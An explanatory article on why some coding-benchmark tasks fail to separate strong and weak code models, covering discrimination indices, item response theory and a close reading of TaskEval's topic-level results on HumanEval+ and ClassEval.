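# Why some coding tasks fail to separate strong code models from weak ones

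## What does it mean for a coding task to separate models?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems used to compare language models that write code. Each problem, or task, consists of instructions, an environment where the code runs, and tests that grade the answer. Tasks with a similar purpose, such as SQL queries (requests to a database) or number sequences, form a topic. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers treat the scores as a ranking. The ranking is only valid if the benchmark contains tasks that better models pass and worse models fail. On many tasks, however, either every model passes or every model fails, and on some whole topics strong and weak models score about the same.

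A task separates two models when one passes it more often than the other. For the task to be useful in ranking, the models that are stronger overall must also be the ones that pass it more often. Both conditions can be measured with simple arithmetic.

### From instructions to a score

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the usual example of a coding benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model is given the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Its change is then checked with one set of tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and another that already passed and should still pass, to catch fixes that break something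 else. The model isn't shown the tests, and it fails the task if any of them fails. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faults in 2024.

A model works on a task through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. In the setup described on the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, the model takes one action at a time, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the output before choosing the next. Epoch AI removes the project's later history from the environment because it contains the human fix. Sixteen of the 500 tasks do not run reliably on its machines, so it scores models on the other 484.

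Some benchmarks award partial credit instead of grading pass or fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks by practising engineers, each with a prompt, an environment, a sealed reference solution (the task author's own correct answer) and a grader that awards partial credit. Four of the seven models tested earned full credit in only 1% to 4% of runs, so pass/fail grading would have put all four in that narrow range. With partial credit, they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is clearly ahead of the other three. Pass/fail grading is still common, though, and makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

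A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often give it several attempts at each task. Its pass rate on a task is the share of those attempts that pass all the tests. (Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes.) The benchmark score is the mean pass rate across all tasks. With one attempt per task, each pass rate is 0 or 1, so the score is the share of tasks the model passed.

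### What the average leaves out

On *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming work inside a game engine, the best configuration solves 46.4% of the tasks, and no configuration solves 43 of them. Those 43 tasks don't affect how the models rank, and readers can't work out their number from the best score alone. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a task solved by every system, or by none, counts towards every score but doesn't help to distinguish the systems.

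Checking which tasks separated the models requires results for each task, and *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that these results are not public for many major coding-agent benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish them, since every benchmark run already produces them.

In an invented example, four models, A to D, each attempt the 100 tasks of a benchmark once. The table gives the results on five tasks (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and the number of passes on the other 95.

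| Task | A | B | C | D | Share passing | Top minus bottom | Correlation with remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Compiler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Cache | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.95 |
| Flaky | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *Other 95 tasks* | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | | | |
| *Whole benchmark* | 73 | 62 | 42 | 33 | | | |

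All four models pass the string task and fail the compiler task. Only the two stronger models pass the cache task, and only the two weaker ones pass the date task. The flaky task has a test that passes or fails at random, and here A and D happened to pass. Over these five tasks alone, A and D both average 60% and B and C both average 40%, so the best model ties with the worst. The date task cancels the lead that the stronger models gain on the cache task, and the remaining 20-point gap comes from chance on the flaky task.

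### Two measures of separation

The simpler measure, the top-minus-bottom index, uses only the models with the highest and lowest overall scores. It is the share of the top group that passes the task minus the share of an equally large bottom group that passes it, so it runs from −1 to +1. With A and B as the top group and C and D as the bottom group, the cache task gets 1 − 0 = 1, the date task gets 0 − 1 = −1, and the flaky task gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

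The measure comes from psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people, where a task is called an item. With more test takers, the groups are usually the top and bottom 27%, a convention from Truman Kelley. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this convention to language models. On classroom exams, a value of 0.4 or above is customarily considered high and a value below 0.2 low (Linacre, 2002, *Item Discrimination Indices*).

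*A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics* (Findley, 1954) gives a mathematical justification for this subtraction. Counting pairs of models shows why it works. If each group has n models, and u pass in the top group and l pass in the bottom group, there are n² ways to pair a top model with a bottom one. The task puts u(n − l) of these pairs in the right order and l(n − u) in the wrong order, a difference of n(u − l). Dividing by n² gives the index, (u − l)/n, which is therefore the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

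The second measure uses every model. It is the correlation between the result on a task and the remaining score, which is the number of passes on all the other tasks. Leaving the task itself out matters, because otherwise it would correlate partly with itself. If x is a model's result on the task and s its remaining score, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)²],

where the bars mark averages over the models. For the cache task the remaining scores are 72, 61, 42 and 33, with an average of 52. The deviations from that average are 20, 9, −10 and −19, and the deviations of the results from their own average are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The products add up to 29, the square root comes to 30.7, and r is 0.94. The same steps give −0.95 for the date task and exactly 0 for the flaky one.

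Real benchmarks contain all these patterns. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* computes the correlation for 567 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, using the results of 66 models. One question reaches 0.84. Others have correlations near zero or below, and on two that the paper plots, some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse. The paper treats these low values as a sign of a potentially problematic question. They are a reason to examine the question, but they don't prove that it is flawed.

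The two measures can rate the same task differently. *Multi-Method Analysis of Mathematics Placement Assessments* (2025) includes an exam question that all 53 students in the top group answered correctly and all 53 in the bottom group got wrong, so its index is 1, the maximum. Its correlation with the total score, calculated from the averages in the paper, is only about 0.67. The correlation is lower partly because it includes the 92 students in the middle, 28 of whom answered correctly, while the index leaves them out. It is also lower because a yes-or-no result cannot follow a fine-grained score exactly.

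The two indices differ more seriously on the string and compiler tasks. When all models get the same result, every x − x̄ is zero, so the correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero and has no value. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 art history questions and could compute correlations for only 831 of them, because all twelve models answered the other 40 correctly. The top-minus-bottom index is 0 in such cases, but it is also 0 for the flaky task, so a designer cannot tell from a zero whether the task was too easy, too hard or a matter of luck.

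### Why a task needs both passes and failures

The trouble with unanimous results shows up in the variance, the usual measure of how far results spread around their average. Let p be the share of models that pass a task. The average result is then p. A share p of the models lies 1 − p above that average and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so the mean squared deviation is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

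If a share p of models pass a task, the variance of their pass/fail results is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the models pass, 0.09 when nine in ten do, and zero when all or none do. The number of pairs of models that the task distinguishes is proportional to this variance. If k of m models pass, the task distinguishes k(m − k) pairs, which equals m² · p(1 − p). Among ten models, a task that five pass distinguishes 25 of the 45 pairs, while a task that only one passes distinguishes nine.

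Variance is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. The cache, date and flaky tasks all have the largest possible variance, 0.25, but only the cache task ranks the models correctly.

Each of these numbers depends on the models tested as well as the task. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), a study of reading tests, defines discrimination as how well an item tells stronger from weaker test takers "within a specified population". If a fifth model too weak to manipulate text were added, the same string task would start to separate the models.

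### Ability, difficulty and discriminant

The share of passes mixes up two things, how hard a task is and how good the models happen to be. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, estimates them separately from the whole table of results. The version that matters most here is the two-parameter logistic model. As Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, write it, the probability that a model passes a task is

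P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's overall ability across all the tasks. The task has difficulty b and discriminant a (most authors call it discrimination). Ability and difficulty share one scale, so θ − b is the margin by which the model's ability exceeds the task's difficulty. With pass/fail grading, the probability P is also the expected score, and it forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability. Changing b shifts the curve left or right, while changing a makes it steeper or flatter.

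When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half and the curve's slope is a/4 (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019, *β³-IRT*). Four invented tasks illustrate this for a weaker model with ability −1 and a stronger one with ability +1.

| Difficulty b | Discriminant a | Expected score, ability −1 | Expected score, ability +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
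| 0 | 0.3 | 43% | 57% |
| −4 | 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the first three rows, the gap between the models shrinks as the discriminant falls. In the last row, the discriminant is as high as in the first, but the gap still vanishes because the steep part of the curve lies far below both models' abilities. The slope at any ability is a · P(1 − P), which has the same form as the variance, except that P is now the chance that one particular model passes. However large a is, the slope is close to zero where a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Hofmann and colleagues use a similar quantity, a² · P(1 − P), to measure how much a result adds to the estimate of a model's ability, and they pick the tasks where it is largest for each model.

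Fitting the curves means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminants that make the observed results most probable, usually with some prior assumptions to keep the estimates reasonable. Four models are far too few for this. Hofmann and colleagues used the results of 102 models, and Liu and colleagues used 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Even then, Liu and colleagues fitted the model to only the 468 of 500 tasks on which results varied. For a task like the string task, any positive discriminant fits the results equally well, provided the difficulty is low enough, so the results alone cannot determine the discriminant.

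The date task causes a different problem. According to *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), the two-parameter model always gives language models with higher ability a higher predicted chance of success on every task. Hofmann and colleagues build this in by requiring *a* to be positive, so their version could at best fit the date task with a nearly flat curve. Chen and colleagues allow negative discriminants, so their curves can fall as ability rises. They use their own beta-distributed model for scores between 0 and 1, however, and its discriminant has a different scale.

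## What does a discriminant of one, or less than one, say?

Studies of language models use the name "discriminant" for several statistics. A value of 1 is the best possible on some of them and fairly ordinary on others. On all the scales described below, 0 means no separation, so a task with a discriminant below 1 can still separate models.

### The same number on different scales

The top-minus-bottom index has a maximum of 1. So does the correlation, which *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) gives as the classical definition of discrimination. A value of 0.9 would be excellent on either scale.

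The discriminant, a, of the two-parameter logistic model has no maximum. When a = 1, the curve has a slope of one quarter at the point where ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, b. The odds of passing, P/(1 − P), equal e^(a(θ − b)) in this model, so with a = 1 each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

The length of a unit depends on a convention. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) point out that the results alone don't fix the scale, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discriminant would leave all the predictions the same. They therefore push the standard deviation of the abilities towards 1, which ties the unit to the spread of the models tested. Adding some much weaker models would lengthen the unit and raise the discriminants, even though the tasks stayed the same.

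*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) also standardises the abilities, but its formula multiplies the discriminant by 1.702, so a value of 1 there has the same effect as about 1.7 in the formula used here. In the one-parameter logistic model, every task has a discriminant of 1 by assumption, so the value carries no information about any particular task.

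On SWE-bench Verified, a discriminant of 1 would be rather low. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted the two-parameter model to 166 public runs and found a median discriminant of 2.3. The discriminants helped to describe the tasks, as this model fitted the results better than one with the same slope for every task. But they made little difference to the ranking of the runs, since the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

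### The beta-distributed model

Chen and colleagues designed their model for scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a pass rate over many attempts. Ability θ and difficulty, written d here, also lie between 0 and 1. The model treats a score as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over that range. Its two parameters are

α = (θ/d)^a and β = ((1 − θ)/(1 − d))^a.

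The expected score E is α/(α + β), which works out as

E = 1 / (1 + [d/(1 − d)]^a · [θ/(1 − θ)]^(−a)).

Odds make this formula simpler too:

E/(1 − E) = ( [θ/(1 − θ)] / [d/(1 − d)] )^a.

The right side is the ratio of the ability's odds to the difficulty's odds, raised to the power a. When ability equals difficulty, the ratio is 1, so the expected score is one half whatever the value of a. The slope at that point is a/(4d(1 − d)). For a task of difficulty 0.5, the slope equals a, so a discriminant of 1 gives a slope of 1 rather than the one quarter it gives in the logistic model. The two slopes are not directly comparable, though, because ability in the logistic model has no upper or lower limit.

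The discriminant also changes the shape of the curve:

- Above 1, the curve is S-shaped, as in the logistic model: flat near both ends and steep in between.
- At 1, it is a straight line if the difficulty is 0.5, and the expected score equals the ability. At other difficulties it bends upwards or downwards.
- Between 0 and 1, it is a reversed S, steep near both ends and flatter in between.
- At 0, it is flat, with an expected score of one half for every model.
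- Below 0, it falls as ability rises, as a reversed S down to −1 and as an ordinary S beyond that.

Chen and colleagues note that the reversed-S curves for discriminants below 1 are better at distinguishing abilities near the ends of the scale. For example, on a task of difficulty 0.5, the expected scores of two very weak models with abilities 0.01 and 0.1 differ by about 1 point if the discriminant is 2, and by about 16 points if it is 0.5.

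In this model, 1 is also the mean of the prior, the distribution of discriminants assumed before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues chose 1 rather than 0 because the discriminant is an exponent. Their experiments used a normal prior with variance 1, which puts half of all discriminants below 1 and about 16% below 0. Among the discriminants fitted for questions from 33 online courses, about 46% were between −1 and 1, and about 10% were negative.

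### Two models on tasks of different difficulty

Suppose one model has ability 0.4 and another 0.7. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Difficulty d | Discriminant a | Expected score, ability 0.4 | Expected score, ability 0.7 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.8% | 84.5% | 53.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 44.9% | 60.4% | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
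| 0.5 | −1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | −30.0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 92.7% | 97.8% | 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 7.5 |

At difficulty 0.5, the stronger model leads by 30 points with a discriminant of 1, and by more than 15 points with a discriminant of 0.5. In the last two rows the discriminant is still 1, but the gap shrinks to 5.1 points on the very easy task and 7.5 on the very hard one. Where ability equals difficulty, the very easy task's curve has a slope of 5.3, compared with 1 for the medium task, but this steep part lies around an ability of 0.05, far below both models.

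On the easy task, raising the discriminant from 1 to 2 cuts the gap between the two models from 5.1 points to 0.6, because both now pass almost every time. Lowering it to 0.5 widens the gap to 8.9 points. A task with a discriminant below 1 can therefore separate two models better than an equally difficult task with a discriminant of 2. Predicting the gap requires knowing the task's difficulty and the models' abilities as well as the discriminant.

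*TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) applies the beta-distributed model to Python tasks, averages the discriminants within each topic, and takes a mean below 1 as a sign that the models perform somewhat similarly. For tasks of middling difficulty, that is fair if it means a smaller gap between models rather than no gap. For very easy or very hard topics, the mean discriminant alone isn't enough to support it. An average can also hide differences between tasks. If one task has a discriminant of 3 and another has −1, their mean is 1, but at difficulty 0.5 the weaker model in the example would do better on the second task.

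### Why the sign can come out wrong

Tambon and colleagues list possible causes of a negative discriminant, including noise, annotation errors and solutions that a weaker model had memorised. The fitting process can also produce a negative discriminant by mistake, because quite different parameters can predict similar scores.

The two models score 92.7% and 97.8% on the task with difficulty 0.05 and discriminant 1. On a task with difficulty 0.95 and discriminant −1, they would score 96.6% and 89.1%. Both models score high on both tasks, even though one difficulty is very low and the other very high. A fitting program that starts with the wrong sign for the discriminant can therefore keep that sign and put the difficulty at the wrong end of the scale. Replacing every ability θ with 1 − θ and every difficulty d with 1 − d, and reversing the sign of every discriminant, leaves all the expected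 scores unchanged.

In *β⁴-IRT*, Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023) measured how often a fit gets the sign of a discriminant wrong. They generated scores for 1,000 simulated respondents on 1,000 items with known discriminants, then tried to recover the discriminants from the scores. The original model got 109 signs wrong. Holding all the discriminants at 1 for the first 1,000 steps of the fit reduced the errors to 37. The errors disappeared when they gave each discriminant a separate sign parameter and started the fit from better values. They chose each item's starting sign from the correlation between respondents' average scores and their scores on that item.

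Tambon and colleagues use software from that project and start each discriminant at a similar correlation. This reduces the risk of a wrong sign, but a correlation across their five models can be negative by chance. They acknowledge that adding more models could change or reverse some of the negative slopes.

### How much a result says about ability

The measure by which Hofmann and colleagues choose the most useful tasks for each model is called Fisher information. Its formula follows in two steps from the two-parameter logistic model. Let u be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the result changes with ability at the rate a(u − P). The average of this rate is zero, and its variance, which is the Fisher information, is

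I = a² · P(1 − P).

The information from a task peaks at a²/4, where the model's ability equals the task's difficulty and the model passes half the time. Information adds up across separate tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table compares a task at the model's level with one that is three units easier.

| Discriminant | Information, ability equal to difficulty | Information, ability 3 units above difficulty |
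|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.037 |

When a task's difficulty matches a model's ability, halving the discriminant cuts the information the task gives about that model to a quarter, so four tasks with a discriminant of 1, or sixteen with 0.5, give as much information as one with 2. When difficulty and ability are three units apart, the task with a discriminant of 2 gives the least information of the three.

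The most useful tasks therefore change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run in which ability rose steadily from −7 to +7. The most informative questions in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, shifted from very easy to very difficult, although each question's discriminant and difficulty stayed the same.

Evaluators can use this to shorten a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes an adaptive procedure that updates the estimate of a model's ability after each result and uses the new estimate to choose the next task. Bulut tried a similar procedure on SWE-bench Verified, using a statistical model that gives every task the same slope, so the best next task is the one whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate. With 25 tasks, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.98 with those from the full benchmark.

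### When the results cannot fix the discriminant

Fisher information also shows why the results cannot determine the discriminant of a task that every model passes, like the string task. The logistic fit keeps improving as the difficulty b moves further below all the abilities θ. The information that one model's result gives about the discriminant is (θ − b)² · P(1 − P), which shrinks to zero as the pass probability P approaches 1. When every model fails, the fit keeps improving as the difficulty moves upwards, and the information shrinks to zero as P approaches 0.

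Many researchers remove such tasks before fitting. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 multiple-choice and preference questions (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Bulut fitted the two-parameter model to only 473 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, since no run had solved the other 27. The median of 2.3 therefore describes only the tasks on which runs differed.

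If a uniform task stays in a Bayesian fit, the prior largely determines its discriminant. The prior mean in Chen and colleagues' model is 1, so a value near 1 may only mean that the results were uninformative. Starting values can have a similar effect. In a small software example by Ferreira-Junior and colleagues, two respondents score 0.99 and 0.32 on one item, 0.89 and 0.25 on another, and 0.87 and 0.45 on a third. All three discriminants are exactly 1 because the program, by default, leaves them at their starting values for the first 1,000 steps, and this fit stopped after 122.

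Saturated tasks also pose a problem for beta distributions, because a code model that passes a task on every attempt scores exactly 1. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) notes that beta distributions cannot accommodate scores of exactly 0 or 1 without an adjustment or an extended model.

Perfect separation causes the opposite problem. On the cache task from the invented benchmark, the best-fitting curve would be a vertical step between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones, and a logistic curve approaches a step as its discriminant grows. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that the estimate for such an item never converges, and that small samples of models make these problems more likely. A very large published discriminant may therefore reflect the prior or a limit set in the software. Land and Bikel, for example, restrict values to between 1/15 and 15.

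The difficulty also becomes unreliable when the slope is near zero. Takayama and Shimizu write the log-odds of passing as a straight line, cθ + k, where θ is the model's ability and c is the slope. The difficulty is the ability at which the line crosses zero, −k/c. Suppose k is 2, so that a model of average ability passes 88% of the time. With a slope of 0.1 the difficulty is −20, and with a slope of 0.01 it is −200. Yet for models with abilities between −1 and 1, the pass rates under the two slopes differ by at most about one percentage point. At a slope of exactly zero the difficulty is undefined.

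This happened often when they analysed the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Of its 14,042 questions, 3,697 had an estimated slope of zero and therefore no defined difficulty. Their method doesn't allow negative slopes, so a question on which stronger models did worse could also get a slope of zero. A few questions with slopes just above zero accounted for most of the overall uncertainty in the difficulties.

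The number of models limits how reliable all these estimates can be. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results based on six benchmarks under 18,000 conditions. They found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable values for individual items when there are few models or when the models' abilities are not normally distributed. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the uncertainty of the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models.

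Using pass rates instead of single pass/fail results can reduce the number of models needed for a reliable fit. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) combined a beta distribution with the ordinary logistic curve and needed significantly fewer models than with pass/fail results. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, querying the same model repeatedly can reduce the noise in its score without adding an independent respondent. Tambon and colleagues collected 90 programs per task from each model, which makes each score fairly precise, but each task's curve is still fitted to only five scores.

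## Which coding topics failed to separate models, and how firm is that finding?

Tambon and colleagues sorted the tasks of two Python benchmarks into topics and compared five code models on each topic. All five did well on statistics and file reading. They also scored fairly alike on turning strings into numbers and on SQL queries, though with many more failures. On adding items to data structures, the two weakest models scored highest. The results on the easy topics are fairly firm for those five models because they depend only on high pass rates. The discriminants, which are slopes that measure how sharply each topic separates strong models from weak ones, are much less certain because five models are too few to fix a slope. Faulty or incomplete instructions also account for some of the strangest results.

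### How the study measured topics

The study first appeared in 2024, with a revised version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2025. Its models date from 2023 and 2024: Code Llama 7B, MagiCoder 6.7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, CodeGemma 7B and GPT-3.5. All are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The published abstract mentions eight code models, but the results below cover only these five.

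The tasks come from HumanEval+ and ClassEval. HumanEval+ adds tests to an older benchmark, HumanEval, and has 164 handwritten problems, each requiring one Python function. ClassEval has 100 handwritten classes. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, called methods. Each ClassEval class has about four methods. Tambon and colleagues treated each method as a task and sampled 200, two from each class. For each task, the model received the outline of the class and had to fill in one method.

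GPT-4 wrote 18 prompts per task, with six wordings at each of three levels of detail, and two authors checked them by hand. The prompts left out the original instructions' worked examples of inputs and outputs, to control how much information each level gave. Each of the five models then wrote five programs per prompt, or 90 per task, for a total of 163,800 programs over 364 tasks. A model's score on a task is its pass rate over its 90 programs for that task.

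Fitting the beta-distributed model to these scores gave estimates of abilities, difficulties and discriminants. GPT-3.5 had the highest ability, with DeepSeek-Coder and MagiCoder tied just behind it, followed by CodeGemma and then Code Llama. The fitted curves accounted for about 93% of the variance in the scores on each benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the discriminants than that high figure might seem to be, partly because the ClassEval fit used 405 parameters (a difficulty and a discriminant for each task, and an ability for each model) to describe only 1,000 scores. A fit can also account for most of the variance mainly by getting the difficulties right, if the tasks differ from each other more than the models do.

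The median difficulty was 0.19 on HumanEval+ and 0.15 on ClassEval, so most tasks were easy for these models. The median discriminant, ignoring sign, was 1.17 on HumanEval+ and 0.98 on ClassEval. The tasks with the highest discriminants mostly had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4. ClassEval had more tasks at the extremes, where a model had at least a 90% or at most a 10% chance of success, and HumanEval+ had more in the middle. The models also differed more on HumanEval+, with CodeGemma and Code Llama having less than a 50% chance of success on over 40% of the tasks, compared with about 25% for the other three.

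Tambon and colleagues sorted the tasks into topics with BERTopic, a program that groups texts by similarity, and then refined the topic names by hand. They discarded tasks that fitted no topic and required at least three tasks per topic, which left 17 topics in HumanEval+ and 21 in ClassEval. For each topic, they calculated the average model score, difficulty and discriminant.

### What the topics looked like

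| Topic | Benchmark | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | ClassEval | Calculating a mean | Easy for all five models |
| File reading | ClassEval | Returning the content of a JSON file | Easy for all five models |
| Retrieving information | ClassEval | Finding data in a dictionary | Easy for all five models |
| Strings to numbers | HumanEval+ | Converting Roman numerals | Difficulty above 0.45, discriminant below 1 |
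| Sequences | HumanEval+ | Fibonacci numbers | Difficulty above 0.45, high discriminant |
| SQL queries | ClassEval | Selecting records by age | Difficulty 0.44, discriminant 0.61 |
| String processing | ClassEval | Removing common words from a text | Weaker models ahead of some stronger ones |
| Adding items to data structures | ClassEval | Adding a course to a list | Negative discriminant |

The first three topics are saturated for these models. About half of the ClassEval topics had a mean difficulty below 0.3, and several had discriminants below 1 or even below 0.75. No HumanEval+ topic had a negative mean discriminant.

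The topics "strings to numbers" and "sequences" both had mean difficulties above 0.45. The models did about equally well at converting strings, whereas weaker models such as Code Llama had particular trouble with sequences. Middling difficulty allows a topic to separate models, but evidently doesn't guarantee that it will.

Other hard ClassEval topics included calculations on data structures, text encryption and replacing characters in strings. A topic on temperature control had a very high difficulty, which the paper attributes to its small number of specialised tasks.

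They also checked whether features of the generated code correlated with the tasks' discriminants. On ClassEval, programs for less discriminating tasks had somewhat more variable assignments per line, but the correlations were weak (between −0.09 and −0.14 for the five models). On HumanEval+, no pattern held across the models. Counting programming constructs is therefore a poor way to guess which tasks will separate models.

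Topic averages can mislead when discriminants have different signs, because a negative discriminant reverses the difficulty scale, so that a low value means a hard task. Suppose one task has difficulty 0.95 and discriminant 1, and another has difficulty 0.05 and discriminant −1. Two models with abilities 0.4 and 0.7 would score 3% and 11% on the first task, and 7% and 2% on the second. Both models nearly always fail both tasks, yet the mean difficulty is 0.5 and the mean discriminant is 0, the same values as for a task on which every model scores one half. The averages should therefore be checked against the individual tasks and the raw scores.

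### Is SQL a shared weakness?

Tambon and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle with SQL, regardless of ability. They give its mean difficulty as 0.44 in one passage and above 0.45 in another.

A difficulty of 0.44 is high for ClassEval, but models can still score well above zero on such tasks. On a single task with difficulty 0.44 and discriminant 0.61, models with abilities 0.4 and 0.7 would score about 48% and 66%, a noticeable gap. In the actual results, however, weaker models did slightly better than some stronger ones on the topic. The low average discriminant could come from many tasks that each separate models only weakly, or from a mix of tasks that favour stronger models and tasks that favour weaker ones.

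The low scores may also be due to the prompts, which left out the worked example. In an SQL task, that example shows the exact string the method should return. A query for people aged 20 to 30 can use BETWEEN or two separate comparisons. Both select the same records, but a test that compares strings accepts only one, so even a model with a perfect command of SQL would have to guess the expected wording. The paper uses an SQL task to illustrate how much an example can matter, and it acknowledges that removing examples may have made some tasks artificially hard.

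Missing information would lower all five models' scores and leave little separation between them, as would a shared weakness in SQL, so the topic averages don't show which is the cause. An evaluator could find out by restoring the examples, or by running the queries on a database and comparing the records they return. Missing information would be the better explanation if every model's score then rose sharply, while the case for a real weakness in SQL would be much stronger if the scores stayed low.

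Until someone runs that comparison, the finding supports only the claim that, when the prompt contained no example of the SQL text ClassEval's tests required, these five models often failed to produce it.

### Tasks on which weaker models did better

When a task has a negative discriminant and a low difficulty, most models fail it, and the weaker ones fail slightly less often. Tambon and colleagues inspected all 12 such tasks and found faulty prompts in eight (seven of the nine from ClassEval and one of the three from HumanEval+).

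One of the faulty tasks asks for a method that calculates the cosine of an angle in degrees, using a helper method, `taylor`, that approximates the cosine with a series. The model can see the helper's name and inputs but not its code, and the prompt leaves out the fact that the reference version of the helper already converts degrees to radians. Most models sensibly converted the angle before calling the helper, so the program converted it twice. For an angle of 60 degrees, this gives a cosine of about 0.9998 instead of 0.5. Code Llama and CodeGemma skipped the conversion more often and therefore passed more often, so the gap in the prompt gave the task a negative discriminant.

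A HumanEval+ task that asks for a function to keep only the integers in a list is harder to classify. GPT-3.5 usually checked each value with Python's `isinstance`, while Code Llama compared its `type` directly. Python treats True and False as a special kind of integer, which `isinstance` accepts and a direct type comparison rejects. The authors found no fault in this task and suggest that the difference between the models may come from the training data or from memorisation. But neither the instructions nor the original examples mention True or False, so whether GPT-3.5 made a mistake depends on how a reader interprets "integers".

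The clearest example of a weaker model following instructions better comes from the topic of adding items to data structures. One task asks for a method that adds a course to a classroom's list if the course isn't already there. The class also has a method that checks for timetable conflicts. GPT-3.5 added an unrequested conflict check, while Code Llama did only what the prompt specified. According to Tambon and colleagues, stronger models often made extra assumptions like this on the topic and so wrote needlessly complicated code. The negative discriminant here reflects a real difference in behaviour, but hardly shows that weaker models are better at programming in general.

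Eight of the 12 prompts were faulty, which is a high rate, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from roughly 39% to 86%. There is also no comparison group of tasks with positive discriminants, similar in number and inspected in the same way. If many of those tasks also had faulty prompts, a negative discriminant would be a poor way to identify faulty tasks.

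ClassEval does seem to have many faults. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found incomplete descriptions, mismatches between the class outlines and the reference code, and tests that depended on files, random numbers or the time. They repaired the benchmark and ran eight newer models on both versions. When the models wrote each method separately, as in the study by Tambon and colleagues, the small Qwen2.5-Coder 7B got 58.6% of methods right on the original version, compared with 53.2% for the much newer Gemini 3 Flash. On the repaired version, Gemini led 71.1% to 61.7%.

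On the same method-by-method test, gpt-oss-120B scored 44.0% before the repair and 45.7% after it, still well behind the much smaller 7B model. When the models wrote the whole class in one go, gpt-oss-120B led on both versions of the test, by 73.4% to 65.2% on the repaired one. So the order of two models on ClassEval can depend on how the evaluator asks for the code. Tambon and colleagues chose the method-by-method format because it gave them more control over the prompts, but a topic that failed to separate their models in this format might separate them in another.

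Another group of tasks had negative discriminants and high difficulties. Models tended to pass these tasks, with weaker models passing slightly more often. The paper attributes the negative discriminants to variation between runs and the small number of models.

### Human ratings of difficulty

Tambon and colleagues also asked developers to estimate how long 120 of the tasks would take, with five estimates per task. They had first planned for developers to solve the tasks, but in a pilot with ten people, several used language models despite being told not to.

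The developers' estimates agreed poorly with the difficulties derived from the models. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval. The developers expected ClassEval to be harder, estimating 20 minutes or more for 40% of its tasks, compared with 17% for HumanEval+. But many ClassEval topics were easier for the models.

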